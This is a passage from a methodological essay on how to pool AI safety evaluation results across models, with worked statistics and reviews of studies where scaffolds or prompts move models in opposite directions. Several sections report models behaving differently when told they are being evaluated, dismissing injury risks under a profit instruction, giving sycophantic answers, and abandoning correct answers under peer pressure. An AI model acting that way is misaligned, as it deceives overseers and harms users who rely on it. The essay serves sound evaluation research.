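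$$\tilde\theta_i = B_i\,\hat\mu + (1-B_i)\,\hat\theta_i, \qquad B_i = \frac{v_i}{v_i+\hat\tau^2}$$

For Opus, the log odds ratio is –0.705 and its variance is 0.0172. The random-effects analysis gave τ² = 0.381 and a mean of 0.098. So $B$ is 0.0172/(0.0172 + 0.381), or 4%, and the estimate moves toward the mean only to –0.670, which changes the odds ratio from 0.49 to 0.51.

With fewer prompts, the same raw result would move much further. These figures keep the mean and τ² fixed.

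| Prompts per cell | Weight on the average | Odds ratio for Opus after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (actual) | 4% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 53% | 0.76 |

Partial pooling is more useful for DeepSeek's apparent gain of 6.8 pp under ReAct. Because the other four effects are close to zero, τ is about 1.9 pp and the average gets 72% of the weight, which shrinks the gain to about 2.1 pp. This is a reasonable correction for selecting the largest of five noisy results, but it depends heavily on τ, which is uncertain. If τ were 5 pp, the estimated gain would be about 5.0 pp.

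### HiBayES and similar tools

The UK AI Security Institute has released software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the individual results, their average and their spread together. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible, and updates it with the data.

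One of their examples estimates a single model's accuracy on coding and reasoning. The number of correct answers in each domain follows a binomial distribution, and the two domains' log odds come from a shared normal distribution. For a study of conditions, the evaluator could instead let the effect vary by model $m$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} = \alpha_m + (\beta + b_m)\,x, \qquad b_m \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

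Here $x$ is 1 under the scaffold and 0 for a direct call, $\beta$ is the average effect, and $\beta + b_m$ is the partially pooled effect for model $m$. The analysis uses individual responses, so extra terms can account for prompts that are hard for every model.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results each. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that its estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. NIST compared a related non-Bayesian method with simpler averages and found that it gave similar accuracy estimates and estimated uncertainty more efficiently, but required more assumptions.

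One of those assumptions is the prior, which can matter a lot in small studies. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. This did little harm with thousands of responses, but an evaluator who reused it for scaffold effects would assume that models hardly differ. If τ were 0.2 instead of 0.62, the weight on the average in the estimate for Opus would rise from 4% to 30%.

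One of the paper's rules for comparing models also seems wrong. Luettgau and colleagues say that two models perform equivalently if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But a model tested on ten prompts has such a wide interval that it could easily contain another model's just because there was so little data. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the models and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter.

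### When shrinkage hides an outlier

Partial pooling works best when effects roughly follow a bell curve around the average. It does badly when most models barely change and one changes a lot, a pattern that safety evaluators should particularly worry about.

Suppose a change has no effect on nine models and makes a tenth 30 percentage points (pp) less safe. The average effect is –3 pp, and the standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is 9.5 pp. With 50 prompts per condition, each estimate has a standard error of about 10 pp, so the average gets 53% of the weight in each model's shrunken estimate. A raw estimate of –30 pp for the tenth model would shrink to about –16 pp. If the analyst estimated τ as zero, which could easily happen with so few prompts, the tenth model's estimate would shrink to –3 pp.

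Shrinkage reduces the average error across all the models, but a developer deploying the tenth model doesn't benefit from better estimates for the other nine. Assuming that effects follow a distribution with heavier tails than the normal would shrink large effects less. The evaluator should also report the raw estimate and run more prompts on the model that stands out. With 5,000 prompts per condition, that model's shrunken estimate would give only about 1% of the weight to the average across models.

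### Leaving out one model at a time

A common check on any of these analyses is to repeat it, leaving out one model at a time. Wang (2026) did this in *Callability Is Not Operability* when testing how changes to software tools affect AI agents from three model families. Letting agents resume interrupted work improved recovery by 100 percentage points, and this held whichever model Wang left out. Having the tools verify results reduced agents' false reports about the outcome by 27.8 points on average, but the benefit depended strongly on the model. The average is therefore a poor guide to how verification would affect a fourth model.

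For the five-model table, Q stays at 25 or above whichever model is left out, so no single model is responsible for all the disagreement. Opus and Llama together account for nearly all of it, which leaving out one model at a time can't reveal. Without both, Q falls to 3.2 (p = 0.20).

The check also provides little evidence about whether an explanation is right. The persona-leakage correlation stays between 0.8 and 1.0 whichever model is left out, but every version of the analysis uses the same prompts, the same scaffold and the same groups created after the fact. A flaw in any of these would affect all the versions.

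A pooled average can also pass a leave-one-out check when opposite effects cancel. If five models gain 15 points and five lose 15, the average is zero, and leaving out any one model moves it by only 1.7 points. The average looks stable, although it is 15 points off for every model.

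## How often models move in opposite directions: evidence from other safety studies

Gringras's study is a single case, so it can't show whether opposite effects are common. Eight other studies from 2025 and 2026 also report results separately by model or language. In some of their comparisons, effects point in opposite directions. In others, a few models account for most of the average effect, or every model moves the same way. Several studies contain more than one of these patterns.

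### Opposite directions

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help carry it out. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help. The requests were in English and six other languages, but the web pages were always in English. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

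The table shows how each model's rates changed between English and the average of the other six languages, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Opened the page | Harmful answers after opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | +18 pp | –19 pp |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | +30 pp | –9 pp |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +22 pp | +7 pp |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +29 pp | –17 pp |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | +10 pp | +15 pp |
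| Gemma-4-31B | +4 pp | 0 pp |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +29 pp | +18 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +23 pp | –5 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +9 pp | +31 pp |
| GPT-4.1 | +30 pp | +22 pp |
| Average | +20 pp | +4 pp |

All ten models opened the page more often in languages other than English. After opening it, they also gave harmful answers more often in those languages, by an average of 4 points, but the changes for individual models ranged from –19 to +31. Sampling noise can't explain those two extremes, because each has a standard error of only about 4 points.

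The harm rate covers only the requests for which a model opened the page, and those requests vary with the language used. Nawal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only requests that each model had also accepted in English. The harm rate still rose for the four closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights), from 45.2% to between 66.0% and 83.9% depending on the language. It still fell for the four smallest models, from 68.9% to between 52.5% and 67.4%.

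The small models often failed to understand the request or to write a usable answer, so the fall doesn't mean that they became more cautious. In a related experiment, the same four models had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. An automated audit of a sample of their harmless answers found that only 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% were claims of language difficulties or unusable text. A small model could lose this apparent advantage if its language skills improved but its safety training didn't.

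Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, found that the same system-prompt note moved two models' refusal rates in opposite directions. The note told the model that this was an evaluation, and that safety researchers would review its response and compare it with its behavior in deployment. In a preregistered test on alignment-related prompts, the note made Qwen3-235B refuse 5.4 percentage points more often (1.4 to 9.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 refuse 6.7 points less often (3.0 to 10.4). The other four models hardly changed. Dividing each effect by its standard error gives about +2.6 for Qwen3 and –3.5 for Opus, both beyond the range test's cut-off of ±2.32 for six models.

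Jonnalagadda had earlier found much larger effects, +21.7 points for Qwen3 and –33.9 for Opus. Those figures cover only prompts on which the model's reasoning didn't mention being tested, with or without the note. The note affects which prompts those are, so this is another "improper" subgroup. In a separate run on 125 prompts from the same safety dataset, the effect was 0.0 for Opus (–10.4 to +12.8) and only +4.0 for Qwen3. Jonnalagadda attributes the discrepancy to averaging over unrelated tasks, but the figures from the separate run already exclude those tasks. The smaller, preregistered effects are probably more reliable.

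Pooled results can also come from different languages. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B, in a residential facility where the pressure on residents gradually becomes more coercive. Some groups received instructions, always in English, to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui scored the conversations with a "collective pathology" index, which rises with private thoughts and sexual content and falls with protective statements.

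Giving the instructions to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese (p = 0.04). This first experiment had 15 runs per condition and was not preregistered. In a second experiment covering 16 languages, the index rose in eight and fell in eight. The changes ranged from +1.87 in Dutch to –2.49 in English and averaged –0.10, although the typical change, ignoring direction, was 0.95.

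Fukui sorted the languages into two groups of eight by the sign of the change, so the reported lack of overlap between the groups' changes was guaranteed. Many of the changes could also be noise. If each has a standard error of 0.7, about what the Japanese results in the first experiment imply, only Dutch and Italian clearly rose. Even so, a Gail–Simon test on all 16 languages would have a smaller sum of 17.5, above the 5% critical value of about 15.7. So some of the opposite effects are probably real, though it is hard to tell in which languages.

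It is less clear that these are effects on safety. The difference between the two groups came almost entirely from private thoughts, which the software detected by looking for brackets and asterisks, and an agent that thinks to itself more often in Dutch isn't necessarily less safe. Sexual and protective content did not differ significantly between the groups.

Fukui also tested GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, with ten runs per condition. In English, the index fell for all three models, though Qwen's fall was not significant.

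| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | –1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | –1.21 | –0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | –0.62 | –0.14 |

Fukui's conclusion that the Japanese reversal is specific to Llama is tentative, because a rough comparison of the Japanese effects gives p ≈ 0.03 for Llama against GPT-4o-mini but p ≈ 0.12 for Llama against Qwen. The instructions also increased protective language reliably with Llama but not in the two newer tests, so it is doubtful that all three models received the same treatment in practice.

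Sometimes the overall result is null and the evidence for opposite effects is only suggestive. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, asked five models to choose the symptoms that a depressed person from a given country would have. In clinical studies, patients from many Asian countries tend to report more bodily symptoms, such as fatigue, and fewer emotional ones than Western patients. Sakai and colleagues tested whether models reproduce this difference better when the prompts for Japanese, Chinese and Indian people are in a local language instead of English.

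The match with the clinical pattern improved in 15 of 30 settings, and the overall test gave p = 0.90. A small DeepSeek model improved in all six of its settings (p < 0.0005), while GPT-4o got worse in all six. A t-test on GPT-4o's decline gives p = 0.09, and a sign test, which counts only directions, gives p = 0.03. The smaller Gail–Simon sum for the five models is about 6.3, just below the critical value of 6.50, and is probably an overestimate because each model has only six settings. The outcome is cultural accuracy, which matters for safety mainly if someone builds a mental-health product on these models.

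In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They called an answer dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, clinically risky and highly consistent when they repeated the question. The average rate of such answers was 8.0% both when the models answered unaided and when they received a report from a multi-step search. With the report, 14 models improved and 18 got worse, which looks like cancellation but may not be.

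Noise alone could produce a split like this. A rate of 8% means about 16 answers per model, and a single changed answer would count a model as better or worse. The counts would be stronger evidence if the size of each model's change were also reported. Average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1% with the search report, so a team looking only at accuracy would not have noticed that overconfidence had not improved.

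### A few models carry the average

An average can also point in the right direction while describing only a minority of the models. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (Eric So, 2026) gave eight models company documents with ambiguous warning signs. In one document, workplace injuries had doubled each quarter, but a safety coordinator noted that they were still below a reporting threshold. Adding an instruction to maximize profitability raised the share of responses that dismissed the risk, by an average of 6.8 percentage points.

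The effect was 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 15 for Grok 3 Mini and 12 for DeepSeek R1. It was close to zero for Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other two models, ERNIE 4.5 and Seed 1.6, responded mainly to a different version of the instruction, which listed the downsides of both raising a problem and missing one.

Each model had the same number of trials, so the eight effects must add up to about 54 points. At least 47 come from o4-mini, Grok and DeepSeek, which leaves an average of little more than 1 point for the other five. Relying on the eight-model average would lead someone deploying one of those five to overestimate the problem, and someone deploying o4-mini to underestimate it by two thirds.

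The sample is too small to establish the paper's claim that Haiku is completely immune. With 150 trials per model in each condition, the standard error of one model's effect could be as high as 5.8 percentage points.

The evidence for the average effect also depends on whether trials from the same model are treated as independent. The main analysis gives p < 0.0001. With standard errors that allow for correlation between trials from the same model, p is 0.031, or 0.060 if the regression also adjusts for model and document. These methods are less reliable with only eight models, but the larger p-values better reflect the uncertainty about models in general.

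The models that contribute most to an average may change with the test settings. A small follow-up by So varied how much reasoning some models did before answering. The effect on o4-mini was about 20 points at low and default effort but only 3 at high effort. If that result holds up, changing the effort setting could turn the most susceptible model into one of the least susceptible.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found a similar concentration in a much smaller effect. To test whether awareness of being tested changes models' answers, they edited the written reasoning of eight open-weight models. They either inserted a sentence about being in an evaluation or removed such sentences, then let the model continue. They compared the answers on four benchmarks of 500 prompts each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

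Inserting the sentence a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no average effect. Cohen's ω, which measures how far two distributions of answers differ, was at most 0.06, below the conventional threshold of 0.1 for a small effect. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the change on the safety benchmark, and every other model had an ω below 0.08.

Effects also cancelled out on the political questions. GPT-OSS-120B moved 26.1 percentage points towards left-leaning answers, while the other models that moved became less willing to take a side. However, most models changed little on most benchmarks, so the near-zero average is a fair description of much of the data. The experiment also covers only test awareness that a model writes down, and a model might react to a test without mentioning it.

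### The same direction in every model

Jonnalagadda's six models responded differently to the explicit note, but their results were similar in another test, which compared refusal rates on 100 prompts written for evaluations and 100 from real use. The prompts came from a set released by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, which had labeled each prompt as one kind or the other.

| Model | More refusals on evaluation prompts | 95% interval |
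|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +13.0 pp | 7.5 to 18.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +12.5 pp | 6.5 to 18.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | +11.0 pp | 4.0 to 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +9.5 pp | 4.0 to 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +9.0 pp | 4.5 to 13.5 |
| Kimi K2 | +7.5 pp | 1.5 to 14.0 |

All six effects are positive, and five remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Cochran's Q is only about 2.7 on 5 degrees of freedom, so there is no evidence that the effects differ across models by more than noise. An average of about 10 points is therefore a reasonable summary for all six.

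We can't infer what caused the effect from agreement between models, though. Nobody assigned the labels at random, and evaluation prompts may differ from ordinary ones in topic, format or how much harmful material they contain. All six models might simply refuse risky requests more often than harmless ones. Testing more models on the same prompts would not rule this out, because the same confounding would affect every model.

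*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) studied conformity in four open-weight models. Each model answered 2,500 questions alone, then saw answers from six simulated peers and answered again. The table shows how much more often models changed their answers when the peers were unanimous than in the baseline, where the peers disagreed with each other.

| Model | Right answers abandoned when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
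|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +91.4 pp | +42.6 pp |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +61.8 pp | +15.0 pp |
| Mistral-7B | +9.6 pp | +15.5 pp |
| Gemma-2-9B | +7.9 pp | +1.8 pp |
| Pooled | +47.3 pp | +18.8 pp |

All four models abandoned more right answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one, so the effects run in the same direction. But the largest effect is more than ten times the smallest, and the pooled figure of 47.3 points is far from the effect for any single model.

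The paper's title describes models as "easier to mislead than to correct", which is fair for the average but not for every model, because the difference between the two columns changes direction. Peers misled three of the models more than they corrected them, but the reverse was true for Mistral. Mistral's odds ratios show the same pattern, at 1.5 for misleading and 2.1 for correcting. Qu and colleagues also point out that the two columns cover different questions, since a question that a model first got wrong is probably harder.

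Another of their results has a similar exception. As the number of peers who committed to an answer rose from none to six (the rest said they were unsure), the pooled share of changed answers rose from 25.3% to 34.9%, but Llama's share fell from 44.0% to 39.4%.

The radiology study had the most uniform result. When Wind and colleagues gave the models a short explanation written by a clinician, dangerous overconfidence fell in all 34, from an average of 8.0% to 1.6%. The clinician knew the correct answer when writing, so this result is closer to an upper limit on what good evidence can do than to what a realistic product would achieve. It still shows that a large and varied set of models can move in the same direction when a change is strong enough.

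### What these studies can say about frequency

Together with Gringras's results, these studies suggest that opposite effects are common enough for evaluators to check for them routinely. The evidence is good for harmful answers across languages and for the note about being evaluated. It is weaker for the depression symptoms and the search reports in radiology, where noise could explain the difference in signs.

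These eight studies do not establish how often models move in opposite directions. They are not a random sample, and each could be included only because it reports at least some results separately by model or language. Even among these, So's paper shows most of the per-model effects only in a chart.

Publication bias could raise or lower a count of how often models move in opposite directions. Researchers may not write up averages near zero, some of which will result from opposite effects cancelling out. But a reversal is striking, so researchers who find one by chance may be more likely to publish it.

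The frequency of reversals also depends on whether we count studies or comparisons. Jonnalagadda's six models moved in the same direction on one comparison and in opposite directions on another, as did the ten models that opened web pages. The share of studies with a reversal would therefore depend on how many comparisons each study made. Counting comparisons would be more informative, but a study with dozens of them could dominate the total.

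Studies that test only a few models will miss many reversals, even with unlimited prompts. If a change makes 10% of all models less safe and the rest safer, a study of five randomly chosen models has a 41% chance of including at least one of the harmed models, while a study of 34 has a 97% chance.

The same arithmetic limits what agreement can prove. If $k$ randomly chosen models all truly move the same way, the 95% upper limit on the share of models that move the other way is

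$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Models tested, all in agreement | Share that could still move the other way |
|---|---|
| 4 | up to 53% |
| 6 | up to 39% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 34 | up to 8% |

Even if all six models tested refuse more on evaluation prompts, a third of models overall could still refuse less. The upper limits on that share assume that the models are independent, so the limits would be too low if the models were trained similarly.

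A systematic count is feasible in principle, and Rücker and Schumacher's check of medical meta-analyses for sign changes is a precedent. For AI safety, researchers would need to choose papers by rules fixed in advance, obtain the counts for each model and condition, and apply the same test for opposite effects to every comparison. They would also need to include unpublished evaluations where they could, since AI companies never release the results of many of their tests.

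## When one pooled number answers the question and when it misleads

A pooled effect can be correct without answering the question people have. Statisticians call the exact quantity someone wants to estimate the estimand. For an average across models, defining the estimand includes specifying which models count and how much weight each one gets. Rice and colleagues recommend judging an analysis by the question it answers, and readers of the five-model table can have quite different questions.

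### Four readers of the same table

A firm that runs one model needs the effect for that model. For Opus under map-reduce, that is –16.8 percentage points, and the other four rows have little bearing on it. A firm that has settled on map-reduce but not on a model should compare the models' safe rates under map-reduce instead of the changes in those rates. Llama's safe rate rose the most, but GPT-5.2's was still higher under map-reduce (45.8% against Llama's 29.8%).

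A vendor whose scaffold runs on many models could reasonably want an average, weighted by how customers divide their use. If each of the five models gets a fifth of the traffic, map-reduce raises the safe rate by about 0.5 pp. If Opus gets 60% and each of the others gets 10%, the average is

$$0.6 \times (-16.8) + 0.1 \times (3.3 - 4.2 + 1.2 + 18.8) \approx -8.2 \text{ pp}$$

With 60% on Llama and 10% on each of the others, it is +9.6 pp.

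Even the right average only helps the vendor decide whether to switch map-reduce on for every model or for none, and most vendors could presumably set it for each model separately. With the Opus-heavy traffic, using map-reduce only for Llama would raise the overall safe rate by 1.9 pp, while using it for every model would lower it by 8.2 pp.

A regulator concerned with total harm needs a count of sycophantic answers. Suppose people send a million prompts like these through map-reduce, split evenly between the five models. Opus and DeepSeek would give about 42,000 more sycophantic answers than if called directly, and the other three would give about 46,600 fewer, for a small net reduction of 4,600. With the Opus-heavy traffic, there would be a net increase of about 81,700. The regulator would also have to decide how bad each answer is, since flattery about someone's politics probably does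 less damage than flattery about a medical decision.

When a researcher wants to know whether a mechanism is general, each study's deviation from the average effect matters at least as much as the average. *Causally-Interpretable Random-Effects Meta-Analysis* (2023) splits each study's effect into these two parts, with the average defined for a stated target population. The results for Opus and Llama are enough to refute both the claim that map-reduce always makes models more sycophantic and the claim that it always makes them less so.

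The same mechanism can also affect every model but raise the safe rate for some and lower it for others. This would happen if map-reduce simply made every model's answers more random. Averaging the changes in safe rate would hide such a mechanism.

### Someone has to choose the weights

These are four averages of the same five effects. The intervals treat all the samples as independent.

| Weights | Average effect | 95% interval |
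|---|---|---|
| Equal | +0.5 pp | –2.1 to +3.0 |
| By statistical precision | +2.1 pp | –0.4 to +4.6 |
| 60% Opus, 10% each other model | –8.2 pp | –11.9 to –4.4 |
| 60% Llama, 10% each other model | +9.6 pp | +6.5 to +12.8 |

Two of these averages are statistically significant in opposite directions, yet none contains an error. Each interval accounts for the noise in the five effects but not for uncertainty about the weights, which can easily be larger. Moving 10% of the traffic from Llama to Opus lowers the average by about 3.6 pp. Starting from equal shares, moving just 1.3% brings it to zero.

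Precision weights come from the data, but they also depend on the choice of scale. Llama gets 27% of the weight on the percentage-point scale, the most of any model, and 13% on the log-odds scale, the least. This is because Llama's safe rates are close to zero, where percentages are less noisy and log odds are noisier. Neither weight is based on how many people use Llama.

Lin, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-effects model*, compare the equal-weight and precision-weight averages and say that the choice should depend on the research goal. Equal weights suit someone who regards all the studies as equally important. With AI models, the equal-weight average depends on which models the evaluator happened to include, so equal weighting is not neutral. Adding a second Llama model with the same result as the first would raise the average from +0.5 to +3.5 pp.

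Medical statisticians have made the same complaint about their own field. *Causally-interpretable meta-analysis* (2023) describes the population behind a traditional pooled estimate as "at best nebulous". It recommends naming the target population first and then estimating the effect in it. A vendor can do this from its own logs, but an outside evaluator usually can't, and each model's share of use changes whenever customers move to a new model.

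### Claims of "no meaningful effect"

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is small, because a small study can miss a large effect. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that the effect is small. The evaluator first chooses a margin, $m$, below which an effect is too small to matter in practice. The usual procedure, known as TOST, then runs two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is $-m$ or lower in one test, and $+m$ or higher in the other. If the evaluator can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

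Gringras preregistered a margin of ±2 pp. Over all the benchmarks, the multi-agent scaffold lowered the pooled safe rate by 0.8 pp (90% interval –1.37 to –0.28), with a standard error of about 0.33. The estimate is about 3.5 standard errors above –2 and 8.6 below +2, so both one-sided tests reject an effect as large as the margin. ReAct also lowered the rate by an average of 0.8 pp (90% interval –1.19 to –0.30). Both effects are also significantly different from zero (p = 0.017 after correction), which is consistent with the equivalence result because an effect can be real and still be too small to matter.

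But these are the effects on each model:

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | –0.8 pp | –3.9 pp |
| Opus 4.6 | –2.0 pp | –1.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 pp | +0.6 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | –2.8 pp | –3.9 pp |
| Llama 4 | +2.4 pp | +3.8 pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro | –2.3 pp | –0.2 pp |
| Pooled | –0.8 pp | –0.8 pp |

The multi-agent effects differ across models by more than noise. A rough calculation from the published rates gives a Cochran's Q of about 27 on 5 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.00005). Llama's gain is about 3.0 standard errors above zero and GPT-5.2's loss is about 3.1 below, so both exceed the range test's cut-off of 2.32 for six models. The scaffold probably helped one model and harmed the other, and both point estimates are larger than the equivalence margin, even though the average effect passed the equivalence test.

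The equivalence result supports a claim about the average over these six models and four benchmarks, but it is almost no evidence about any one model or benchmark. Five models that each gained 3 points and a sixth that lost 20 would also average –0.8 pp. Gringras describes the effects of these two scaffolds on safety as negligible or almost negligible, which is fair for the pooled index but too strong for GPT-5.2 or Mistral.

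Testing each benchmark separately helps only partly. The multi-agent scaffold passes on just one of the four benchmarks, XSTest/OR-Bench. ReAct passes on three, including sycophancy, where the 90% interval is –1.1 to +1.7 pp even though DeepSeek gained 6.8 pp on that benchmark under ReAct.

A claim about every model requires testing each one. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compares 12 models' accuracy in the two languages and runs a separate equivalence test for each model. All 12 pass, but the margin of ±10 percentage points is very generous. Four of the models have detectable differences of up to 4.8 points, and a safety team might well care about a difference that size.

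Tighter margins take a lot of data. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed when the same prompts go to both versions of a model:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of prompts on which the two versions' results differ. Singh describes this as giving 80% power if the true difference is zero, but that is the power of each one-sided test alone. Both tests must reject, which happens only about 60% of the time, so the whole procedure needs about 39% more prompts to reach 80% power.

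On sycophancy, 27% of the five models' answers changed between direct calls and map-reduce. At that rate, it would take about 5,800 prompts to show that one model's effect is within 2 percentage points of zero, and Gringras had 500. With 500 prompts, even an estimate of exactly zero could only have shown that the effect was within about 3.8 points of zero.

Researchers may also be tempted to choose the margin after seeing the data. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one made smaller to use fewer computing resources) was equivalent to the original, and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin the data support, which is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For the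 multi-agent scaffold, this margin is 1.4 pp for the average effect but about 6 pp for GPT-5.2, so the first number could easily mislead a developer using GPT-5.2.

### A case where pooling works

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached that answer. One way to test this is to change an intermediate value in a problem and see whether the model's answer changes to match. Some evaluators analyze only the problems the model originally got right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, asked whether this restriction makes models look more faithful than they are.

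The faithfulness test used arithmetic problems, for which a program can calculate the right answer before and after the change. The odds ratios below compare the odds of passing the test on problems the model originally got right with the odds on problems it got wrong. The intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Problems | Rise in score from keeping only correct answers | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
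|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | +7.4 pp | 1.84 (1.43 to 2.37) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 300 | +6.0 pp | 1.59 (1.01 to 2.51) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | +2.4 pp | 1.33 (0.74 to 2.41) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | +1.6 pp | 1.36 (0.51 to 3.65) |
| Pooled | 1,600 | | 1.70 (1.39 to 2.08) |

Pooling is a good way to test whether this method of selecting problems inflates faithfulness scores, because all four estimates have the same sign and differ no more than chance would predict (Q = 1.3 on 3 degrees of freedom, I² = 0%). Two of the four results are too noisy to show anything by themselves, and a power calculation from the pilot data suggests that GLM-5.2 alone would need more than 5,000 problems to detect the effect. Pan and Pan also chose the pooled Mantel–Haenszel test as their main analysis in advance, and the result stays significant whichever model they leave out.

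The pooled result is weaker evidence about models in general. GLM-5.3 has about 65% of the precision weight, and without it the pooled odds ratio falls to about 1.47 (p = 0.025). The four models come from two developers, so they may not be four independent pieces of evidence. Even if they were independent and all four true effects were positive, up to 53% of other models could still have negative effects.

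The I² of 0% doesn't rule out effects in opposite directions either, because its 95% interval extends to about 80%. On the log-odds scale, the pooled effect is 0.53 and the interval for τ runs from 0 to about 0.5. If τ were 0.5, roughly one model in seven would have an effect in the opposite direction. In a separate run of 50 problems, each with a suggested answer that was usually right, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a negative gap (–3.8 pp), though it was well within noise.

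The pooled odds ratio of 1.70 also can't correct another model's score, because the rise in percentage points depends on how often the model is right, and is zero for a model that gets every problem right. The main results all come from arithmetic, so nobody knows whether the ratio is close to 1.70 for reasoning in ordinary language. Pan and Pan recommend that evaluators score every problem when they can, which makes a correction unnecessary.

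### The case for pooling anyway

The best argument for pooling is that it increases statistical power. Without pooling, the faithfulness study would have two significant results and two inconclusive ones, and a careless reader might conclude that the problem affects only some models. Pooling loses this advantage when the effects are in opposite directions.

Pooling also helps keep researchers from mistaking noise for a real effect. With five models and four benchmarks, some result will look striking by chance, and people can easily invent a reason why, say, DeepSeek in particular should respond well to ReAct. Partial pooling also guards against this, while still allowing the estimates to differ between models.

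Few members of the public will read a table of six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds, but they may remember a single number. This is an advantage if the number is roughly right for most of the models it covers. The pooled number for map-reduce and sycophancy is not, and people could remember "Opus got much worse and Llama got much better" almost as easily as "no average effect".

Someone who gets more flattery from Opus is no better off because a stranger gets less from Llama. Averaging the two results assumes that one person's gain can offset another's loss, a moral assumption that is easy to overlook in the arithmetic. The five-model average depends heavily on it. With equal weights, the gains total 23.3 points and the losses 21.0, so the balance becomes negative if a lost safe answer counts 11% more than a gained one.

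Combining gains and losses into one number can still be justified when the same decision must apply to every model. A regulator who had to permit or ban the map-reduce scaffold for all models, for example, would need to weigh the models it helps against the models it harms. But this is rarely necessary with AI models, because a developer can test each one and use the scaffold only where it helps.

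Even a result for one model, such as the –16.8 pp for Opus, is an average, and opposite changes also cancel within single models. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one benchmark. The share of questions on which the two differed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons, accuracy was identical, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right.

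It makes sense to split results only as far as someone can use them to make a choice. A developer can choose a model, but usually can't know in advance which prompts will get worse answers with a scaffold, and some answers would change on a second run anyway. So a net effect for each model is usually detailed enough. But if most of the worse answers go to a group the developer could identify, such as users who state their politics, that group needs its own estimate.

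## How to report results that differ between models

Evaluators can report an average and still show that results differ between models. To do this, they need to make a few decisions before the run and report some extra numbers afterwards, most of which they already have.

### Before the run

An evaluator who wants an average should write down in advance which models it covers and how much weight each one gets. The five sycophancy effects average –8.2 or +9.6 percentage points (pp) depending on the weights, so an evaluator who chose the weights after seeing the results could get either conclusion. The evaluator should also name in advance the few splits they will test, such as open against closed weights, because with five models many splits will look significant by chance.

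The plan can also list other choices that might change the result. Gringras listed 29 and used a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many combinations of choices. The main curve covered 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers, and an exploratory one covered 384.

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six AI agents that wrote entries in simulated radiology records, with and without safeguards that checked each action before it took effect. Their planned analysis estimated the safeguards' effect on each agent separately. The average over agents was exploratory and gave each agent equal weight. They wrote that the pooled figures describe "the average across the six tested agents, not LLM agents in general". Any study that averages over models could easily include a sentence like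 that.

### Showing every model

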